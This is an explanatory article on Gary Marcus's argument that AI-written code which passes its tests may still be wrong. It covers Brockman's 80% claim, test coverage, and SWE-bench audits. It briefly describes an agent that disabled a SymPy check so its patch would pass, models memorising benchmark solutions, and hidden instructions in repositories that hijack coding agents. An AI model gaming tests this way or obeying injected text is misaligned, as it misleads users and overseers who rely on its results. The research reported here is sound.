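# Gary Marcus's critique of AI-written code: passing tests versus correct, secure and maintainable software

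## Brockman's 80% figure and the terms of the dispute

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. By the spring of 2026, several of the companies that build them said that well over half of the code in their own new software was AI-written. Code is AI-written if a language model produced it, even if a person later edited or reviewed it.

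On 1 May 2026, the technology news site TNW published *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which assessed the 80% figure given by Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI. The article countered it with a point from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, that code that compiles and passes its tests is not necessarily correct, secure, maintainable and well architected. Marcus endorsed that wording the same day in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*. What the 80% was a percentage of is less clear than the headline suggests.

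### Three different quantities

Brockman made the remark at AI Ascent, a yearly conference that the venture capital firm Sequoia runs for founders and researchers. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates the event to 20 April, though reports put the talk on 30 April, the date of the video. Alfred Lin, a partner at the firm, had asked how startup founders should build when each new model may overturn what they made with the last one. Brockman told them to "lean in". He thought that during December agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", and so from a sideshow to "the main thing that you're doing" (transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026).

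An agentic coding tool, or coding agent, is a language model that reads a codebase (all of a program's code), edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. OpenAI's is called Codex. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the Codex of 2021 completed lines of code for a programmer, whereas the current one takes a short description of a task and returns a full set of changes.

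The "you" in Brockman's sentence refers to his audience, or to developers in general. He was giving advice to founders and did not say how the figure was calculated. TNW's headline, which relies on a Business Insider report, has "the company's code", meaning OpenAI's, instead of "your code". JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*, a repost of a Benzinga story, is closer to Brockman's wording, with "developer code in a single month".

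Brockman had spoken about OpenAI's own code elsewhere, on the Knowledge Project podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026) dates to 22 April. Asked how much of it AI now writes, he said "it's hard to know what percent is not", as quoted in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. The answer includes no number, but if anything it points to a share above 80%. TNW printed the phrase directly beneath the 80% figure, and a reader would naturally take one as a comment on the other.

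The third version came from an interview in early April. Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked what had happened in December 2025 to make people trust AI to code for hours without interruption. Brockman replied that new models went from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". TNW rendered this as "typical engineering tasks", which is narrower than what he said. He gave the example of a website that had taken him months to build by hand when he was learning to code, and that he had used for years as a test prompt. For much of 2025 the models needed about four hours and a series of prompts to get it right, but in December they needed only one prompt.

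This last quantity measures what models can do, which can differ greatly from what they actually do. A team whose tools could handle 80% of its tasks might hand over only a tenth of them, out of habit or caution. Brockman made this point to Kantrowitz, describing an "overhang" between what the models can do and how people use them. So the claim about 80% of tasks doesn't by itself show that models write 80% of code, even though both statements describe a rise from 20% to 80% in the same month.

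All of these figures are probably best treated as impressions in round numbers. In the Sequoia talk, Brockman also said OpenAI was "about 80% of the way" to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that figure is clearly not a measurement. He does not give 80% as the share of OpenAI's own code written by AI in any of these quotations.

### One change, from request to merge

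The rest of the dispute involves a few everyday programming terms, and one hypothetical code change is enough to introduce them. Suppose an online shop's discount codes still work after they expire, and a developer asks a coding agent to make each one stop working at the end of its last day.

The agent first searches the codebase for code that handles discounts. It then has to decide where to put the new rule. The rule could go in the part of the program that calculates prices, which every other part uses, or directly in the checkout page. Either would work today. This is a choice about architecture, meaning how a program is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. Say the agent picks the checkout page and writes forty lines.

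Next it compiles the program, translating the source code into a form a computer can run. Compilation fails if the code breaks the rules of the programming language, for example by using a name that is not defined anywhere. Success shows only that the code obeys those rules, so a version that cancelled every discount a day early would still compile.

The agent then runs the test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. One test might apply a discount code that expired yesterday and check that the full price is charged. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits its forty lines and tries again, often many times with no person involved. If nobody wrote a test for a customer whose time zone is hours behind the shop's, every test can pass even though that customer loses the discount too early.

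When everything passes, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines it adds and removes. A reviewer reads it and may ask for corrections. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, then decides whether to merge the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared codebase. On a small team, the reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person, who may also be the developer who gave the agent the task.

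OpenAI has described an internal project in which Codex wrote the repository from the first file onwards. After five months, the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools. Three engineers had directed the work, and about 1,500 pull requests had been merged, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. To read everything Codex produced, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day.

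The forty lines still have to be maintained after they are merged, a stage most accounts of AI coding leave out. If the shop opens in a second country, or starts selling through a phone app with its own checkout, somebody has to find the expiry rule, understand it and move it. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can make such changes. AI coding also puts more load on the systems around the code. Every reported that OpenAI's engineers can ship code ten or even a hundred times faster than before AI, and that staff outside engineering now submit changes too. For the people who keep the company's internal systems running, it was closer to "staying afloat". Emma Tang, who heads one of those teams, said they use the word "deluge" a lot.

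The 80% figure measures the first step in this sequence, as the share of code written by AI. The forty lines would count towards it even if the agent put the rule in the wrong part of the program or the customer abroad never got the discount. A company that counts code only after it is merged is still measuring who or what wrote it.

### Lines written, or work in which AI had a part

Even as a statement about writing code, the figure is ambiguous, and TNW offered two readings. It could mean that AI tools write 80% of the lines committed to the codebase (saved to the project's recorded history), which is a claim about productivity. It could also be a claim about usage, meaning that AI is involved somehow in 80% of the coding work, perhaps by completing a line, suggesting a tidier version, or drafting something that a person then rewrites.

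The two measures can produce very different figures for the same work. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests in a week, totaling 1,000 lines. An agent wrote one entire pull request of 200 lines. Engineers wrote seven more with some help from automatic completions, which supplied 100 of the 700 lines. The last two, totaling 100 lines, involved no AI. The AI therefore wrote 30% of the lines and contributed to 80% of the pull requests, but it wrote only 10% of the pull requests by itself.

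In a second version of this example, the only change is that the agent's single pull request is the tedious code that connects the shop to a new payment company, and it runs to 2,700 lines instead of 200.

| What the team counts | Agent's change has 200 lines | Agent's change has 2,700 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that AI wrote | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 2,800 of 3,500 (80%) |
| Pull requests in which AI had some part | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
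| Pull requests that AI wrote from start to finish | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

In the second week the team could announce 80% on either of TNW's readings, although people still led nine jobs out of ten. The count also depends on who gets credit for edited lines. If an engineer rewrites half of the agent's lines before the merge, two companies may well attribute them differently.

TNW thought the usage reading was more likely because Brockman said it is hard to know what percent is not written by AI. That seems a weak reason. He said this on the podcast about OpenAI's own code, and could just as naturally have said it if the company had stopped tracking who wrote what. His sentence from the Sequoia talk, in which tools are "writing" 80% of your code, seems closer to the first reading if taken literally. But Brockman was speaking loosely, and the quotations don't show which he meant.

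The choice has consequences outside engineering. TNW pointed out that technology companies had laid off thousands of engineers over two years, and that managers increasingly cited productivity gains from AI. If the accurate description is that AI has some part in most tasks, those layoffs may be outpacing the gains.

Google's figure, which many reports set beside Brockman's, is better defined. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's Cloud Next conference in April 2026 that 75% of all new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that the share was 25% in 2024. The figure covers new code rather than all code, at a named company, and includes a second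 step of the sequence, approval by engineers. But it is still unclear what counts as generated. Pichai also described the workflow as "truly agentic" by 2026, with engineers supervising agents instead of prompting a tool for completions as they once had. The 25% and the 75% may well describe different kinds of work as well as different amounts.

The clearest statements come from people describing their own work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, "each one 100% written by Claude". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon gave the same percentage for their own work. On any reading, some engineers at the leading laboratories had stopped writing code by hand months before the Sequoia talk. Marcus's objection would stand even if Brockman's figure were 100%.

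### Who answers for merged code

In the talk where he gave the 80% figure, Brockman also said that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for all the code it merges (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%*). In February, gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026) had already covered his recommendations for working with agents, which included making a named person accountable for every piece of merged code. Brockman called managing AI-generated code at scale "an emerging problem" that would need new processes to keep quality high. Chris Nicholson, hosting an online event for OpenAI, likewise spoke of "keeping humans responsible for every line that ships".

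But someone can be responsible for code without having read it. Brockman explained his idea of responsibility most fully in the Kantrowitz interview. He said that if your agent breaks a website and a user suffers, the fault is yours and not the agent's, and "you cannot abdicate responsibility". But he also compared the user of an agent to someone who has hired a general contractor to build a house and can ignore many of the details. He said people should step back from the lower-level work once they "have built trust with a system that it will do a good job". In Stratechery's later *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described software engineers as becoming directors, who supply the vision, judgment and feedback while the machine handles the syntax.

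The remaining question is what the trust should be based on. A passing test suite is the easiest evidence to get, since an agent can produce it in minutes and people can check it without reading any code.

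## What Marcus argued

Marcus objected to treating that evidence as sufficient. His objection became known through a sentence in the TNW article, by Ana Maria Constantin, that contrasts "code which compiles and passes the tests it was given" with "correct, secure, maintainable, well-architected software". The wording is TNW's. The article does not put the sentence in quotation marks or say where Marcus made the point. It does quote him directly on whether artificial general intelligence is near, but that quotation is not about code quality. It comes from a keynote he gave at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*.

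Marcus used the sentence as the title of his Substack post and called it "a paraphrased quote from me". So he accepts the content, but he did not point to an original either. The closest remark in his earlier writing is probably in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose* (2025), where he says that writing code is one thing, debugging it is another, and maintaining it a year or a decade later is harder still. That remark does not mention tests.

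The next sentence in the TNW article is also easy to mistake for Marcus's, but it is TNW's gloss. It says that anyone can verify in seconds that code passes tests, while checking that code is correct, secure and maintainable requires the judgment that has historically been the bottleneck in engineering. "In seconds" is generous, since a large test suite can run for hours. TNW's sentence also introduces an economic point that Marcus's post does not make: writing code faster may not speed up engineering much if judgment is the slow part.

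### The post and Brockman's supposed concession

Marcus's post is only a few short paragraphs long. In it, he praised TNW for reporting a nuanced point correctly, then gave his own version. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of what is already there. Marcus wrote that this next-word prediction goes "a surprisingly long way" in producing code but does less to ensure that the code is robust. He told coders to beware, "especially vibe coders with little experience", and said the warning applies "10x, if not 100x" to devotees of OpenClaw, a very popular AI agent. He gave no data, and the multipliers are rhetorical.

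*Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) defines vibe coding as prompting a model for an application, trying it out and prompting for changes without ever looking at the code. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. Marcus tends to use the term more narrowly, for attempts by amateurs to build what would once have taken a team of engineers.

Marcus also credited Brockman with "sorta kinda acknowledging" his point. TNW had presented a remark from the Kantrowitz interview as an acknowledgment, but Buntz was already quoting the remark on 2 April, four weeks before Marcus's post, so it cannot have been a reply to it. Brockman called current AI "very jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones. His example of a superhuman task was writing code, where "the AI can just do it", which is nearly the opposite of conceding Marcus's point. Brockman's comment at the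 Sequoia event that managing AI-generated code at scale is "an emerging problem" would have been better support for Marcus.

### Four claims

The paraphrase and the post contain four separate claims, and they need very different evidence.

One claim is purely logical, so better models cannot make it false. Code can pass its tests and still be incorrect, insecure, poorly structured or hard to maintain. A single example proves this, such as a discount code that passes its tests but expires too early for a customer abroad. Tests miss some errors because they try only some inputs, and they miss security flaws because attackers pick inputs that the test's author never imagined. Tests that compare outputs cannot measure maintainability or architecture at all, however many cases they try, because these properties are not about outputs. For example, the shop could put the expiry rule in the pricing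 code or on the checkout page, and both versions could produce identical outputs. One would still be harder to change when the shop launches its phone app.

The logical point matters only if the gap is large in practice, which is an empirical claim. To test it, researchers could take many AI-written changes that passed their tests, then run tests the agent never saw, search for security flaws, ask maintainers whether they would merge the changes, or count the repairs over the following months. They would need to do the same with human-written changes. Marcus did not say how large he thinks the gap is, so no single result could refute him. But if AI-written code that passes its tests turned out to be about as sound as competent engineers' code, his warning would lose most of its force.

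Marcus blamed next-word prediction for the faults in AI-written code, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written three weeks earlier, on 11 April. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and stressed that it is "NOT a pure LLM". A leak of its source code had revealed what he took to be a core of 3,167 lines in the style of classical AI, with explicit if-then rules and 486 branch points. On X he put the total at 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, according to the aggregator traeai. Marcus calls such a combination of neural networks and hand-written rules neurosymbolic, and he has advocated it for 25 years. If the best coding agents are not pure next-word predictors, next-word prediction can hardly be the whole explanation for faults in their code.

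The two posts can be reconciled, though Marcus did not spell out how. Compilers and test suites are exact, rule-based programs. Attaching them to a language model should help most with what they check, which is whether code compiles and passes tests, and least with everything else. On this view, a neurosymbolic agent would show the gap he described. Perhaps without meaning to, Marcus gave an example in Claude Code, the tool he admired most, which by his own account worked but was poorly structured. In the same April post, he called its symbolic part "a mess" and said the field needed major advances in software engineering.

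Marcus's 2025 posts give a more testable version of the causal claim. In *Is vibe coding dying?*, he wrote that the problem lies in going beyond the training data, so vibe coding can be fine for something very familiar but is less reliable for anything else. He had made the same complaint about Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who had used AI to build an app that suggests lunches from a photo of a fridge. Marcus quickly found an existing project on the code-sharing site GitHub that did essentially the same thing. If familiarity matters, quality should fall as tasks become less like published code, even when a person would find them equally hard. A rival explanation, that training rewards models for passing tests, would predict faults on familiar tasks too, wherever the tests leave something unchecked.

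The last claim concerns who gets hurt. Researchers could test it by giving novices and experienced engineers the same agent and comparing the resulting software. Some informal evidence supports Marcus. The programmer Steve Krouse, quoted in Willison (2025), thought the worst case was a non-programmer vibe coding a large project that they intend to maintain. When something breaks, they can only ask the AI to fix it, which Krouse compared to paying off one credit card with another. A commenter on Marcus's post, who identified as the chief software architect of a messaging application, reported doubling or tripling their output with no loss of quality by correcting nearly every change the AI proposed. The commenter worried about people without that experience using the same tools.

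Experience may protect people less than the post implies. Marcus had written in 2025 that an experienced developer in a hurry could approve a bad change, and that almost every developer is in a hurry. Mims (2026) reported in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* that two engineers who built OpenClaw's core were warning of a flood of bad and potentially dangerous code.

Even Amazon, which has many experienced engineers, had a run of outages in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote that the company held a mandatory meeting about them and that some reportedly resulted from AI coding features. In one outage, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon disputed the explanation, saying that only one incident involved AI tools directly and that the root cause was an engineer acting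 on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. The case is therefore weak evidence about code quality, but it does show that failures may harm customers who have never written code, a group Marcus leaves out of his warning to coders.

### Marcus's record on AI coding

Marcus had been making parts of this argument since about October 2024, when enthusiasts were promising that AI would make programmers ten times as productive. In response, he cited two recent studies. One, of 800 programmers, found little improvement and more bugs. The other found a 26% gain for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. He concluded that the improvement was modest and might come with weaker security and more technical debt, the extra future work that design shortcuts cause.

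His criticism of Roose in March 2025 was bolder because it included forecasts. He argued that the first 80% of a solution is often easy and the last 20% extremely hard, as with driverless cars. He predicted that errors in automatically written code would "likely persist for decades", especially in genuinely new systems, and that large projects would need competent software architects for at least another decade or two. It is too early to judge either forecast.

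The following month he cited press coverage of a Microsoft study in which AI struggled to debug reliably. The study predates the models of December 2025 and provides little evidence about current agents. Marcus also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said of AI agents in general that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest". This argument has held up better. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of completing 5,000 is practically zero.

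Coding agents can correct errors by running tests and trying again. If this removes nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step. The chance of a run without errors then rises to about 90% over 100 steps, but it is still below 1% over 5,000 steps. The errors left in the code are the ones the tests did not catch, so Hassabis's arithmetic fits the argument about passing tests better than the argument about debugging, where Marcus used it.

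Marcus accepted that AI can help programmers. In a profile from May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he complained that the industry's fixation on language models would delay AI "that can help us beyond just coding", which implies that it already helps with coding. Three months later, in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Marcus and the security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2025) granted that the newer coding agents "can be extremely powerful and save massive amounts of time", but concluded that the best defense would be not to use such agents at all.

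That essay is mostly about attacks on the agent while it works, whereas "secure" in the 2026 paraphrase describes the finished software. An attacker can hide instructions in a public code repository, such as in white text on a white background, and an agent that reads the file may carry them out on the developer's computer, even if all the code it writes is flawless. In a related demonstration, Hamiel and a colleague broke into CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews code, and gained the ability to change code in more than a million repositories. They reported the flaw, and the company fixed it. Marcus and Hamiel held that the risk grows with how much an agent may do without asking, which helps to explain why Marcus singled out OpenClaw's users.

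By late 2025 Marcus thought events were proving him right. In *Is vibe coding dying?*, he repeated his view that amateurs' AI-written code would never be "remotely reliable" for complex applications, though it was fine for demonstrations. He pointed to a chart, posted by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, that showed months of declining use of vibe-coding tools. Within a few months, however, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code. Their statements don't refute his claim about amateurs, but they suggest that the decline in 2025 was weak evidence of a lasting trend and a poor guide to how good the tools would become.

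Marcus's praise grew warmer in 2026, but he kept his reservation. In February the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote in an essay, viewed nearly 50 million times, that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. Marcus replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that the essay "stumbles on the facts, especially with respect to reliability". Two months later he paid tribute to Claude Code but said it was not perfect "or even close". In July someone asked him on X why he treated it as a failure that AI laboratories now surround their models with symbolic tools and harnesses (conventional software that manages what a model reads and does). He answered "I don't!", as traeai recorded, and he regards the change as a vindication.

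### The same is true of human code

People also write code that passes its tests but is wrong, insecure or badly organized. Programmers knew this long before language models existed, which is why they review each other's work. So the claim that passing tests doesn't guarantee good code gives no reason, by itself, to trust AI-written code less than code written by people.

Marcus's best answer is that passing the same tests can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who wrote the code. Suppose an experienced engineer drafts 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty, and the tests catch 8 of those. Of the 92 changes that pass, 2 are faulty, or about 2%. Now suppose an AI drafts 100 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and the tests again catch four in five. This time 68 pass and 8 of them are faulty, or about 12%. The tests catch the same share of faults in both cases, but a pass is much weaker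 evidence that the AI's change is correct. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on whether AI-written changes really are faulty more often, since a pass would be stronger evidence for the AI's code if they were faulty less often.

The risk of merging AI-written code may also depend on what its faults look like. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, lists many ways human programmers go wrong, from slips of attention to overconfidence, and argues that a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot the resulting mistakes. A language model produces probable text, so its code tends to look right even when it is faulty. If so, AI-written code could be riskier to merge than human code even if it had no more faults, because reviewers would miss more of them. Next-word prediction would then contribute to the problem, though in a different way from the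 one Marcus described.

Another answer is that tests were never the only evidence people had. When an engineer wrote the discount rule by hand, the team also knew that somebody had thought the problem through and could explain the decision later. In September, the engineer Ewerlöf (2026) argued similarly in *Coding is NOT solved* that code is a side product of reaching clarity and that people cannot hand their understanding over to AI. Ewerlöf, who builds AI coding tools, agreed that nobody needs to read the code of a proof of concept or a program for personal use. But when a team merges an agent's work unread into software that other people rely on, it has little evidence beyond the test results.

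## Correctness: what a passing test suite shows

Code is correct if it does what people wanted on every input it will receive. A test suite tries only some of those inputs, so a developer has to assume that the code handles the rest the way it handles similar inputs that were tested. That assumption is often right, which is why testing is useful, but code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no one tested.

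### A ten-line function and three tests

Suppose the online shop's coding agent writes this Python function to decide whether a discount code still works. The function takes today's date and the last day the discount code is valid.

```python
def code_is_valid(today, last_day):
    """Return True if a discount code still works.

    It works up to and including its last day.
    """
    if today.year > last_day.year:
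        return False
    if today.month != last_day.month:
        return today.month < last_day.month
    return today.day <= last_day.day
```

The function compares the years first, then the months, and then, if the months match, the days. The agent runs three tests.

| Today | Code's last day | Expected answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2027 | 31 December 2026 | Expired | Expired |
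| 9 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Valid | Valid |
| 10 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Expired | Expired |

All three tests pass. Together they run every line of the function, so its line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100%.

On 20 December 2026, a customer enters a Christmas code that is valid until 10 January 2027. The current year is not later than the expiry year, so the function goes on to compare the months. It rejects the code because December is month 12 and January is month 1, even though the code has three weeks left. The programmer forgot that a code can run over New Year, and none of the tests uses a code that expires in a later year.

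There are 730 × 730 = 532,900 possible pairs of dates in 2026 and 2027, and the three tests cover about one pair in 178,000. The function gives the wrong answer for 66,430 pairs, about 12.5% of the total. Three pairs picked at random would still all miss the fault about two-thirds of the time.

A computer could try all 532,900 pairs very quickly, but it would need the right answer for each, which would have to come from a second program that somebody already trusts. If the shop stored times to the second instead of dates, there would be about four quadrillion pairs, and checking a million per second would take about 126 years. Formal proof and property-based testing can cover far more inputs, but most teams rely on hand-picked tests.

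### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers have relied heavily on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks released in 2023, to find out how often AI-written code passes its tests and is still wrong. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request that also added or changed tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, but not the added or changed tests, and returns a patch (a set of edits).

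OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests used for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is applied, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. For the shop, a fail-to-pass test might try a discount code that expired yesterday, while a pass-to-pass test might check that a valid one still lowers the price. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes both groups.

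This grading can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong patch that passes the tests, usually because they try too few inputs, as with the Christmas code. A false negative is a correct patch that fails the tests, usually because they check for a detail that the task never mentioned. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

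OpenAI first worked on the false negatives. In 2024 it had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI released 500 tasks that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model was 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the old tests had probably understated models' ability by a good deal.

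The tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, whose code is widely available online. Marcus expects language models to do best on familiar work like this, so error rates here may well be lower than on large or unusual projects.

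### Rechecking the patches that passed

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three coding agents. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues first ran the rest of each project's tests and found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something. One patch apparently encoded login-session data in a form that an existing decoding function could not read. A developer who ran the full suite before merging would have caught these errors.

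Next they looked for faults that the full suite missed. They had a language model write tests that would pass with the developer's fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the other way round. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. This proves that the two versions behave differently but not that the agent's is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't describe the correct behavior in the disputed case. They extrapolated from the 22 to estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong. If the 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

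One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, the library raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real coordinates. The developer corrected the faulty check, but the agent disabled it in that mode, which removed the error and also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. The tests didn't catch this because they tried only points with real coordinates.

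Yu, Zhu and colleagues reported a much smaller effect in *UTBoost* (June 2025). They also had a language model write extra tests, looked for cases where the developer's fix and the agent's patch gave different results, and reviewed those cases by hand. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test results had also misread some of them, letting through more wrong patches. Correcting both problems lowered the leading agent's score only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

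That low figure probably reflects the limits of the search more than the quality of the patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *UTBoost*, searched much harder. It used a newer model, GPT-5, to write tests for lines that the original tests never ran. The model then generated plausible but wrong patches and, whenever one passed, wrote another test to catch it. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete, typically handling the main case but not the edge cases.

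This is the highest of the estimates, and there are reasons to be careful with it. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the model's first tests were too strict and would have rejected correct patches, so the researchers corrected them by hand. Had they excluded those tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches did not, so they would fail if someone had stored the password as a number. The researchers count this as an error, but by their summary, the issue called only for a change in how the program passes the password on. The stronger test arguably adds a requirement.

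Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, measured how weak the tests were without relying on any agent's patches. They made small edits to the developer's fix that changed its behavior, then ran the original tests on the edited versions. In 77% of the 500 tasks, at least one edited version still passed, which shows that a wrong patch could pass most of the test suites. The figure is not an estimate of how many AI-written patches are wrong, because the researchers were trying to create versions that would pass.

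When they examined a sample of these tasks, the most common reason, in 55.8% of cases, was that the tests covered too few inputs. In other cases, the tests skipped part of the code that the fix had changed, or ran it but checked too little of the result. They then wrote tests to close the gaps and ran them on patches from ten leading agents. Average scores fell by 6.6 percentage points, which means about 8.5% of the accepted patches failed the new tests.

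A Django task shows why tests that satisfied the developer may not be enough to check an agent's work. The task was to change how the function `escape()` writes certain characters. Another function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, has to undo that step, so the developer updated both. One agent updated only `escape()`. Its patch could break links, but it passed because the developer's tests checked only the output of `escape()`. The developer evidently knew about `urlize()` and may have seen no need to test it. Tests written for a developer's fix tend to cover the mistakes that developer had in mind, and an agent may make others.

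These studies suggest that between one in twelve and one in five of the accepted patches were wrong. The true share could be higher. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost's method on the same ten agents, with a newer model than the original study used. It rejected 129 patches and their own method rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists, so each method missed most of what the other caught.

The results are good evidence for Marcus's claim that the gap between passing tests and being correct is large enough to matter, but they don't show that the gap is larger for AI than for people. All four studies use the developer's fix as the standard of correctness, so they cannot find mistakes in it. Comparing AI with people would require judging both kinds of patch against a separate standard. Whether a maintainer would merge a correct patch is a different question, which the AI evaluation group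 METR has studied.

Better models also appear to leave fewer faults. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available, each had 21 of 396 accepted patches fail, or about 5%. The worst agent had 45 of 376 fail, or 12%. The patches in all these studies come from agents of early 2026 or before, and models released since may do better.

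### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tasks and to models having seen some of the tasks during training (contamination).

The company looked for flawed tasks among 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of a program. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working patch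 without a function of that name failed immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task had not asked for. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems, and the benchmark's task described only one of them but used the tests for all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed because of the other two.

If about 82 of the 500 tasks are close to impossible, a model that solved every other task would score around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash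 about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. When a model remembers the solution, a pass is weak evidence of how it would do on unpublished code.

The audit and the studies of accepted patches reached seemingly contradictory results because each examined only one kind of case. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it mostly found tests that were too strict. Wang and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, so they could find only tests that were too lenient. Brand and Denain's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty has the same limitation, because they based it on 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. They warned separately that missed bugs might be inflating scores. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

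OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It soon had doubts about that one too, as top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that looked for errors in both directions. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task independently, and their reviews found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

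Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, or instructions that left out requirements the tests enforced, which makes scores too low. Others had tests that barely checked the requested feature, which makes scores too high. In a few cases, the instructions pointed the model towards the wrong behavior. In this audit, the AI reviewers were less likely than the engineers to notice weak tests, which let wrong code pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, while the AI reviewers did so in only 4.1%.

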